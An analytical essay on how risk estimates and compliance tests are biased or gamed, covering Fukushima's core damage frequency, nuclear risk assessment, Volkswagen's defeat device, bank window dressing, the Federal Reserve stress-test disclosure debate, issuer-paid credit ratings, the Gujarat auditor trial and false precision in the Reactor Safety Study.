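Before the March 2011 accident, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated a CDF for its Fukushima Daiichi plant of about $10^{-6}$ per reactor-year at full power. According to the National Research Council, the calculation covered only events inside the plant, so it excluded tsunamis. It also treated each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor without power could get it from a neighbouring unit. After the tsunami, no neighbouring unit could supply power to Units 1, 2 and 3, although Unit 5 did get power from a surviving generator at Unit 6.

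TEPCO had dealt with tsunamis separately, by choosing a wave height that the plant should withstand. By TEPCO's account, a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002 gave a height of 5.4 to 6.1 metres. The society had developed the method at the request of the electricity companies' federation. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) reported that the flooding around them reached a height of 14 to 15 metres.

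#### Who knew of higher estimates

Higher estimates had existed for years. Also in 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. According to 失敗学会, a Japanese association for the study of failures, the body put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at 20%, and in March 2008 TEPCO used the warning to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres.

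TEPCO then asked the civil engineers to revise their method, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In December 2008 it made another trial calculation, based on a tsunami that struck the same coast in the year 869. A scientist explained the research on that tsunami to the regulator in February 2009. TEPCO presented its own higher estimates to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the 2011 tsunami.

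TEPCO had some grounds for doubt. TEPCO (2011) reported that a survey had found no sediment from the tsunami of 869 in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. But the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant. They also knew that a wave larger than the civil engineers' estimate could damage the core by knocking out the seawater pumps. TEPCO took no protective steps, and the regulators didn't require any. The parliamentary inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

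#### A wrong hazard or a gamed number

TEPCO's CDF was low because the calculation excluded tsunamis, but the evidence doesn't show that TEPCO gamed the figure. Excluding tsunamis was normal practice. Japanese assessments covered only internal events, no guidelines for assessing tsunami risk existed yet, and since 2003 the regulator had let owners decide whether to carry out assessments at all. TEPCO's design height was a wrong estimate of the hazard, but correcting it would not have changed the CDF.

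A 20% chance of such an earthquake in 30 years is about 0.7% a year. If only one in 100 of these earthquakes sent a wave that wrecked a core at Fukushima, including tsunamis would have added about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ per reactor-year, about 70 times the total that TEPCO had calculated.

TEPCO's request for a revised method looks more like model shopping. The company may honestly have doubted the 15.7-metre result, but it probably wouldn't have asked for a review if the trial had produced 5 metres. In the meantime, it kept a design height that its own calculation gave it reason to doubt, and avoided the cost of protecting the plant against a larger wave.

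### Where money depends on the result

American plant owners can save money when the calculated risk is low. An owner asking to test equipment less often, or to keep it out of service for longer, can support the request by calculating how much the change would raise CDF. Siu and colleagues explain that the Commission regards an increase of up to $10^{-6}$ per reactor-year as small. Lochbaum cites the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, where the Commission let the owner test certain valves every ten years instead of every two.

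In the example of the two pumps, suppose the owner wants more time for maintenance, so that each pump would be unavailable 1.5 times in 100 instead of once. If the failures are independent, CDF rises by $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$, which exceeds the threshold. If the owner then argues that trained operators would fail only one time in 20 instead of one in ten, the calculated increase falls to about $0.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The pumps and the maintenance plan have not changed, and the new assumption about the operators could be correct.

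The Commission also grades inspection findings by their calculated effect on risk, using both its own models and the plant owner's. An owner has reason to argue for a low grade, because a higher one brings closer oversight.

Decisions about safety upgrades also depend on the core damage frequency (CDF). When the Commission considers a new requirement, or an owner applies to extend a licence, analysts put a money value on the harm an upgrade would prevent. Suppose an upgrade costs $2 million and prevents half of all core damage accidents at a plant with 20 years left to run, and that an accident would cost $10 billion. The upgrade is worth buying if the CDF is $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per year, because it prevents $5 million of expected losses, but not if the CDF is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, because it then prevents only $0.5 million.

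Siu and colleagues stress that calculated risk is never the only basis for a decision. The Commission also considers safety margins and whether the plant keeps several independent layers of protection. They add that a calculated increase in CDF is more reliable than CDF itself, because the same model produces the figures before and after the change, so many of its errors cancel. Errors from omitted hazards don't cancel. If a model leaves out floods, an owner could stop inspecting the flood doors and the calculated increase would be zero.

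### Recalculating to get under a line

The nearest thing to a documented case is the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, first calculated a CDF of 1 in 3,030 years, roughly three times the safety goal that Lochbaum uses for comparison. It then recalculated and got 1 in 12,500 years, just within the goal. Lochbaum concludes that the owner adjusted the calculation until it met the goal.

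That may be what happened, but Lochbaum cites no document or witness and doesn't list what the owner changed. The owner could have altered the plant, found better data or removed overly cautious assumptions. The timing and direction of the change are suspicious, as they were when JPMorgan replaced its risk model. But the JPMorgan investigators also had records of staff pressing for quick approval of the new model while their office was over its limit.

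Recalculated figures can fall for an ordinary reason. Siu and colleagues describe how analysts start with deliberately cautious assumptions and then study the largest contributors to risk more realistically. If every first estimate is too high, this is harmless, because the estimates that nobody revisits still overstate the risk.

But if some first estimates are too low, the analysts correct the scenarios that look largest and leave the underestimates alone. This understates the risk even when the analysts are honest. A firm that deliberately fixed only the errors that overstate its risk would also understate it, so an outsider couldn't tell from the result whether the bias was deliberate.

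Calculated risk has fallen across the American fleet as well. According to Siu and colleagues, studies from the mid-1990s implied about one core damage accident per century for 100 reactors, and later studies implied about one every two centuries. The drop reflects real improvements to plants and changes in modelling, though some plants' figures went up.

So the evidence of intent is much weaker than in banking. Researchers showed that banks had more exceptions when they were short of capital, and that German banks charged higher interest on loans whose risk they had understated to the regulator. A similar study of reactors could test whether calculated increases in CDF bunch just below $10^{-6}$, or whether figures fall further at plants with more to gain from a change. No such study seems to have been published. The lack of proof isn't strong evidence of honesty, since Lochbaum reports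 that few owners had sent the Commission their updated assessments, and the public could see only the old ones.

Most of the documented optimism has explanations other than gaming. Whole industries used the same narrow scope, regulators accepted it, and the Commission itself defended a doubtful assumption at Susquehanna. Owners had little incentive to look for missing hazards, which could keep risk estimates low without anyone intending it.

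### Japanese and American figures

TEPCO's figure of $10^{-6}$ left out fires, earthquakes and other external hazards. The American figures collected by Siu and colleagues, which range from about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, include them, so it isn't fair to compare the two, though TEPCO's figure looks extremely low beside the American ones.

Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, using 11 Japanese reactors and 26 American reactors of the same general type and generation. They counted only internal events at full power and removed internal flooding where they could. They report that the Japanese figures are on average about a tenth of the American ones. The values they list for each plant show a somewhat smaller gap, with the American average about seven times the Japanese average and the American median about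 five times the Japanese median.

Part of the gap may be real. Japanese plants added safety equipment after Fukushima, and an estimate for one plant suggests that two sets of additions each roughly halved its CDF. Many of the American figures are older. Some Japanese reactors also switch automatically to recirculating the cooling water, which removes a chance for operators to make a mistake, although some American reactors do this too.

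The data may explain another part of the difference. Japanese analysts assume lower failure rates than American analysts for several important components, such as emergency diesel generators, and for some items the rates are about a tenth as high. Better maintenance or incomplete reporting of failures could explain the lower rates. Narukawa and colleagues didn't rerun the calculations with common data, so they can't say how much each cause contributes.

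For many of the Japanese reactors, the latest CDF is higher than the one from 2004, even though the plants now have more safety equipment. Narukawa and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier assessments were not sound enough to support regulatory decisions. They connect it with what George Apostolakis, a former member of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has called Japan's "10^-6 culture". An industry that expects a figure of one in a million may not look hard for reasons to doubt it, though the higher figures don't show that anyone chose the earlier inputs to reach that number.

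### Standards and peer review

In 2000 Lochbaum complained that plant owners didn't even share a definition of core damage. The profession has since addressed much of that criticism. American engineering societies wrote a standard for risk assessments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed both the standard and the industry's peer review system.

These checks should catch unsupported failure rates and credit for equipment that doesn't work, but they do less to catch missing hazards. According to the National Research Council, as of 2014 the Commission didn't require owners of existing plants to widen the scope of their assessments unless a licensing request needed it. The Commission's own models wouldn't always include the missing hazards, because most covered only internal events at full power.

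The rules for new reactors are stricter. Their risk assessments must cover internal and external events and every mode of operation, from full power to shutdown, and owners must keep the assessments up to date. A 2019 law required the Commission to write another set of risk-informed licensing rules, known as Part 53, for advanced reactors.

Completeness matters even more for these reactors because their calculated risks are so low. Siu and colleagues give a range of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per reactor-year for new designs. Suppose the analysts overlook a hazard that would damage a core once in a million years. At an older plant with a CDF of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the omission would understate the risk by about 2%. For the new design with the lowest calculated risk, the missing hazard would be 25 times the total calculated risk.

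## Tests known in advance and checkers paid by the checked

A regulator with a sound method and an accurate instrument can still get a misleading number if the firm behaves differently during the test than it does the rest of the year. The regulator then has to change when and how it measures, and sometimes who does the measuring, because a better model or a more precise instrument won't fix the problem.

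### Volkswagen's defeat device

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs. American regulators certified cars with a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation describing software that Volkswagen had built into its diesel cars to recognise this test. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the official procedure, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit. The notice covered about 482,000 cars.

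The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so a car at 40 times the limit emitted 2.8 grams per mile on the road. A more sensitive laboratory instrument would only have added a decimal place to the low laboratory reading.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. According to the statement of facts it accepted, supervisors had realised around 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet stricter American limits and still attract enough buyers, so they chose to use software that would get the cars through the test. American law calls this a defeat device, a component that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving without an accepted reason such as protecting the engine. The laboratory readings were true, but Volkswagen committed fraud as well as gaming the test because it had told regulators that its cars complied.

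Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions by putting portable equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the limit, while a BMW generally stayed at or below it. The BMW's result made it harder to blame the equipment or the driving conditions. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled its cars, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted to the software only after regulators refused to approve its models for the next year.

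### Smaller banks on the last day of the quarter

A bank can prepare for a test without software to detect it if the date is known in advance. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposures, with no adjustment for how risky they are. Suppose a bank has \$40 billion of capital and \$1,000 billion of exposures on a normal day, a ratio of 4%. If it cuts its exposures to \$800 billion for the last two days of a 90-day quarter and the regulator looks only at the last day, it reports 5%. To report 5% without cutting its exposures, it would need another \$10 billion of capital.

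Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, looked for this in the American market for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. Banks can easily shrink for a few days by letting these loans expire and then taking out new ones. Munyan found that non-American banks withdrew an average of \$170 billion from one large part of the market at the end of each quarter. That was about 10% of that part of the market, and more than double its fall during the turmoil of 2008.

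American leverage rules use daily averages for assets on the balance sheet, while several other countries' rules used the figure for the last day of the quarter. If the reporting date caused much of the quarter-end drop in borrowing, one would expect the drop to be concentrated among foreign banks, as it is. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as customers tidying up their own accounts.

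The accounts were accurate, and the banks really were smaller that day. English hospitals did something similar when they brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waiting times. Reporting an average is a good remedy. In the example above, the average exposure is about \$996 billion, so the bank would report a ratio of 4.02% and gain little from the two-day reduction. In 2019 the Basel Committee agreed that large international banks should disclose leverage ratios using daily averages of these loans, alongside the quarter-end figures.

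Averaging the results of repeated laboratory tests wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because its software detected the test conditions and its cars could have passed every day. Road tests would have caught it, as long as the software couldn't detect those too.

### Should the Federal Reserve publish its stress test?

Banks can also prepare for a test of what might happen to them. Each year the Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much capital each large bank would lose. The result helps set the stress capital buffer, an amount the bank must hold on top of its minimum capital. As the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains, the calculation takes the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the imagined recession and adds a year of planned dividends. There is also a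 floor of 2.5%. With $c_0$ for the starting ratio, $c_{\min}$ for the lowest projected ratio and $d$ for the dividends, all as percentages of risk-weighted assets:

$$\text{Buffer} = \max\left(2.5\%,\; c_0 - c_{\min} + d\right)$$

Suppose a bank has \$500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test, and its dividends equal 0.5% of those assets. Its buffer is 3.5%, or \$17.5 billion. If the bank buys a contract that would pay \$5 billion in exactly this recession, the lowest ratio rises to 10% and the buffer falls to \$12.5 billion.

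Some banks bought contracts like this in the late 2010s, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Michael Barr is a Federal Reserve governor and was its vice chair for supervision from 2022 until early 2025. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a deep recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They also expired quickly and would have been far too expensive to renew once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Banks had only a partial description of the models at the time, so this is evidence that they will game the test, but not of how much more they would do with a full description.

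*An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks' capital ratios rose more than other banks' in the quarter when a test began and fell back afterwards. The Federal Reserve cites this study in its proposal as evidence on window dressing.

#### The case against publication

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would publish its models and seek comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Banking associations, which had long complained about the secrecy, sued that month. The Board approved detailed proposals in October 2025 by a vote of 6 to 1, with Barr opposed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025).

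Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. A bank that knows a model is too lenient on some type of loan can hold more of those loans all year, not just on the day of the test. If every large bank does so, all of them will be exposed to the same mistake. Barr also expected banks to hold smaller voluntary cushions and put less effort into their own risk models, since the Federal Reserve's model would be the one that mattered for capital.

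Barr's other main objection was that banks would complain about the parts of a model that overstate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understate them. The regulator's corrections would then lower the estimated losses, just as a firm can lower its own risk figure by correcting only the errors that raise it, though the regulator may be acting in good faith.

A long comment process can also stop a regulator from updating its test. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, gives the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008. Their regulator took more than five years to get its stress-test models through public comment and then never updated them. The tests missed the risks building up.

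In his October statement, Barr said that banks would have appeared to keep \$115 billion more capital in the 2024 or 2025 test if the Federal Reserve had used its proposed new models of credit, market and operational losses. The Federal Reserve said that changes to its model of banks' revenue would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. The \$115 billion is not an estimate of the effect of gaming, and neither Barr nor the Federal Reserve has published one.

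#### The case for publication

Supporters argue first from fairness. A bank's capital requirement affects how much it can lend and pay to shareholders. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks had no meaningful way to appeal against a calculation they couldn't fully see. She also complained that the requirements varied unreasonably from year to year.

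Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that public comments would improve both the models and confidence in them. Stephen Miran, another governor at the time, noted in Miran (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, that the test itself had never faced rigorous outside testing. Miran's point is strong because a secret model can contain the same kinds of errors as a bank's own model, and nobody outside can find them. Secrecy could also protect the regulator from embarrassment. Goodhart similarly suspected that authorities who set a target have reasons to overlook its failures.

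Some evidence suggests that feedback can correct a model. The Federal Reserve's proposal cites an appeal by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which won a reduction in its buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% in 2024. The appeal shows that outsiders can find mistakes, but Goldman did so without full publication, and it was challenging a figure it thought too high. Academics and public-interest groups could point out errors that make buffers too low, but they have much less money at stake and fewer people to do the work.

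#### Fixing the date of the balance sheet

For the 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve published its draft scenarios in October 2025 but tested balance sheets as they stood on 31 December, so banks had about two months to adjust. Governor Lisa Cook warned in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that this gave them "a window to change their answers to score better". She still voted for the changes, partly because the Federal Reserve had decided to leave capital buffers unchanged that year, which removed most of the reward for gaming the test.

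Barr (2026) also objected to that decision in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that it left banks with outdated requirements and that the year's model changes had made the test less severe. In June, Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell less in the test than in any year since 2020. Safer banks, a milder scenario or weaker models could each have produced that result, so it is poor evidence for either side.

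For later years, the proposal moved the balance-sheet date back to 30 September, before the draft scenarios come out. It also gave the Federal Reserve a year, rather than five months, from which to pick a date for testing trading positions. A bank that wanted its positions to look safer on that date would have to keep them that way for much longer. The drawback is that the test uses balance sheets three months older.

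Moving the date stops banks from rearranging their books after reading the scenario, but they can still prepare by studying the models, because the models mostly stay the same from year to year. New guides for writing scenarios also narrow the range of recessions that banks have to prepare for.

#### The vote of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that its Board had approved the final rules, again by 6 to 1. Chairman Kevin Warsh, Philip Jefferson, Bowman, Cook, Jerome Powell and Waller voted in favour, and Barr voted against (Federal Reserve, 2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions came from public comment.

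The final rules largely follow the proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two imagined market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count. From 2028 the buffer will use the average of a bank's last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

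The second market shock makes gaming harder, because a contract that pays out in one shock may be worthless in the other. Averaging slightly reduces a bank's reward for looking safer than it is in a single year, but it also means that when a bank really has become riskier, only half the increase counts in the first year.

Barr would have preferred to stop using the test to set capital requirements. Banks would face higher fixed requirements instead, and the Federal Reserve could keep its models secret and change them quickly. Barr concedes that fixed requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

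#### What the theory of secret tests recommends

Economists have found that a regulator should sometimes reveal its model. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) considers a bank that knows things about its assets that the regulator doesn't. If the bank knows the regulator's model, it can buy bad assets that the model will pass, but if the model is secret, the bank may avoid good assets for fear of failing.

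A simplified example shows both effects. A bank can make a good loan, which earns it \$6 million, or a bad one, which earns it \$4 million but leaves other people with a large expected loss. The regulator's model treats loans of this type either leniently or strictly, and can't tell good ones from bad. If the model is strict, a bank that has made the loan fails the test and loses \$10 million. With $p$ for the chance that the model is lenient and $G$ for the bank's gain, a bank that doesn't know the model will make the loan if:

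$$pG - 10(1-p) > 0$$

The bank makes both kinds of loan if the regulator publishes a lenient model and neither if it publishes a strict one. If the regulator keeps the model secret and $p = 0.5$, the good loan has an expected value of −\$2 million, so the bank still makes neither. If the regulator keeps the model secret but makes the test easier, so that $p = 0.7$, the expected value is \$1.2 million for the good loan and −\$0.2 million for the bad one, and the bank makes only the good loan.

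So a secret, easier test can work better than either a published test or a secret, harsh one. But this depends on the bank's appetite for risk. If the bad loan earned the bank \$5 million instead of \$4 million, it would be worth \$0.5 million under the easier secret test, so the bank would make it too. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be best when banks are keen to take risks, or when a shortage of capital isn't very costly.

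The theory doesn't settle the American dispute. The Federal Reserve already published a good deal about its models, so its choice was between partial and full disclosure. The theory also concerns a tradeoff between gaming and lost investment, whereas Waller argues that publication makes the model itself more accurate. Publication could be worth some gaming if outsiders find many serious errors, but they had little means of judging how wrong the models were while the models were not fully public.

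### Ratings paid for by the issuer

Unannounced tests don't help much if the tester wants the firm to pass. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors in mortgage-backed securities relied on ratings from agencies that the sellers chose and paid. A bank would put thousands of mortgages into a pool and sell slices of the income. The safest slice took losses last and could receive the top rating, AAA. Investors accepted a lower interest rate on that slice, so the seller wanted it as large as possible.

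Suppose one agency will give AAA to 70% of a \$1 billion pool and another will give it to 80%. If the AAA slice pays one percentage point less interest than the next one down, hiring the second agency saves the seller \$1 million a year. The first agency can see that it will lose business unless it relaxes its standards.

This selection causes a bias even if no agency relaxes its standards. If three honest agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the seller always picks the one offering the largest AAA slice, that slice will be about four points too large on average. An investor who sees only the winning rating cannot tell this bias from favouritism.

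*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debts, often including slices of mortgage-backed securities. It found evidence of more than selection. A leading rating agency had often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model produced. These adjustments were largest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA slice, and the obvious legitimate reasons didn't explain them well. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for the lower AA rating.

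Few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country, and the agencies' usual defence is that their models failed like everyone else's for that reason. This may explain much of the damage, but it doesn't explain why an agency would depart from its model in the seller's favour. However, sellers paid for all of the ratings in the study, so it has no investor-paid ratings to compare them with.

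*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) makes such a comparison using older data. In the early 1970s, the agency Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, such as for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The study covers ordinary bonds from decades before the mortgage boom, but it is better evidence that who pays matters, because the payer changed for only one of the two agencies.

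Large sellers of mortgage-backed securities bring a rating agency more repeat business, so the agency has more reason to please them. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that securities from large sellers fell more in price than similarly rated securities from small sellers, mainly among securities sold from 2004 to 2006. Investors had also demanded higher yields on the large sellers' securities when they were first sold, which suggests that some investors doubted the ratings. These findings are consistent with favouritism but don't prove it, because large sellers may have differed in other ways.

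### The audit trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on checkers paid by those they check comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left them unchanged for the rest.

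The trial ran for two years and changed several things together in the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant couldn't reward or punish them.
- Independent technicians measured a random sample of the same pollution sources again soon after the auditor's visit.
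- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

The researchers also had technicians repeat some measurements at the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with about a fifth of the repeat measurements. If the plants had really cut their pollution to just below the limit, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

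Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Auditors in the treatment group, where the new rules applied, were about 80% less likely to do so. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully at the treatment plants. So the old system's false reports didn't come mainly from poor equipment or a lack of skill.

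The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The reduction came mostly from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. The regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

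#### Where the same remedy would work

The trial shows that the same people can produce much more accurate reports when the rules of their employment change. It is stronger evidence than the ratings studies because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the trial tested several changes together. Ending the plant's payments to its checkers might have achieved little without the repeat checks, or the repeat checks might have produced most of the improvement on their own. A regulator that copies only one part therefore can't count on the same result.

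The repeat checks also depended on having something to measure. A technician can return to the same chimney and take another reading within days. Nobody can take a second reading of a carbon baseline or of a hazard missing from a nuclear risk assessment, so an independent checker could work honestly and still approve a bad number. Bank supervisors are in a better position because they have backtesting.

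Random assignment needs enough competent checkers. Three agencies dominate credit ratings, and if all three use similar methods, it matters less which one a seller gets. An agency that receives work at random also has less reason to do it well unless someone scores its accuracy, which can take years for a bond. In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, to study a system for assigning agencies to rate securities like these. The Commission reported in 2012 but never set up such a system.

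Honest reports reduce harm only if someone acts on them. The heaviest polluters in Gujarat cut their pollution because they expected penalties. A voluntary standard-setter that earns fees from the projects it approves may be slower to penalize them. If no regulator receives the results, a company that hires outsiders to evaluate its AI model could ignore what they find.

A firm that knows when it will be tested can also fool independent checkers. An honest laboratory would have passed Volkswagen's cars, and an honest auditor who books a visit two weeks ahead may measure a plant on its cleanest day of the year.

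## When a number is more exact than the knowledge behind it

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports, often by giving error bounds that are too narrow. Suppose a reactor's true core damage frequency is 4 in 100,000 per year, and three analysts have the same thin evidence about it. The first reports a range of 1 to 20 in 100,000, which is vague but justified by the evidence. The second reports 1.4 in 100,000, give or take 10%, which is both wrong and too exact. The third reports 4.0 in 100,000, give or take 10%, which happens to be right, but the evidence doesn't justify such narrow bounds.

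An analyst whose estimates are too high about as often as too low is unbiased but may still claim too much precision. If an analyst gives many 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true value. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow. Backtesting checks value-at-risk estimates in a similar way, but reactor core damage is too rare to check this way.

False precision can occur without gaming, for example when an honest analyst follows a standard method and reports the bounds it produces. Round numbers can be falsely precise too. Without error bounds, "1 in 100,000" implies that the risk could not be 1 in 100.

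### What error bounds leave out

Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is about the inputs, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is about how the calculation combines them, for example whether it treats two pumps as failing independently. Completeness uncertainty is about causes of harm that the calculation omits, whether or not the analysts know about them.

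Published error bounds usually cover only uncertainty in the inputs. Analysts give each input a range, draw values from those ranges thousands of times, and run the same model on every draw. The spread of results shows how much the answer could vary with the inputs, assuming the model is right.

A range calculated from uncertain inputs can miss the right answer if the model makes a wrong assumption, as the two backup pumps from the nuclear example show. Suppose each pump fails between 0.5 and 2 times in 100 attempts. If the model assumes independent failures, the chance of losing both pumps is between 0.25 and 4 in 10,000. But if each pump fails once in 100 attempts and 5% of those failures disable both pumps, the chance is about 6 in 10,000, which is outside the calculated range even though the range for each pump was correct.

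*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from nuclear weapons. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, designers who knew the stakes and understood the physics involved predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, outside that range, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and gave its results an uncertainty of a factor of 5, which for this estimate means a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

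The NRC made bolder claims in its press release. It called the risk "very low" compared with other risks and said that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Hendrie (1979), the agency's chairman, later sent these claims to Congress along with a retraction.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. They thought a factor of 5 was too small but did not offer a replacement.

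This position is coherent because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the estimate, while each still adds to the uncertainty. The study gave little credit for plant crews' ability to improvise, which made the risk look higher, and treated common-cause failures inadequately, which may have made it look lower.

The calculation that the reviewers attacked hardest concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion. If one failure in 100 involves all the rods, all three fail once in a million. The study treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

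$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 500 times the geometric mean. The analysts had no good reason to prefer either average. The geometric mean also falls sharply if the lower bound is absurdly low. If they had set that bound at $10^{-14}$, their answer would have dropped tenfold, while the ordinary average would hardly have changed.

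Lewis and colleagues also objected that the study had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100, without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Some of the study's probability distributions rested on only a few data points. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement, noting that racetrack odds match race results remarkably well, but wanted extra caution where the experts had no experience.

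The reviewers called the study's method sound and its picture of reactor accident probabilities the most complete then available. They urged the NRC to use such methods more widely, especially to find out which accidents mattered most. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown.

Defenders of the study conceded that it overstated its precision. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed about the uncertainty.

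In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Hendrie enclosed instructions that still allowed staff to use the estimates to compare designs, with the criticisms in mind, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. The NRC also supported wider use of risk assessment, as the reviewers had recommended.

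Later accidents provide a rough check on the study's estimate. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate but just inside the study's bounds.

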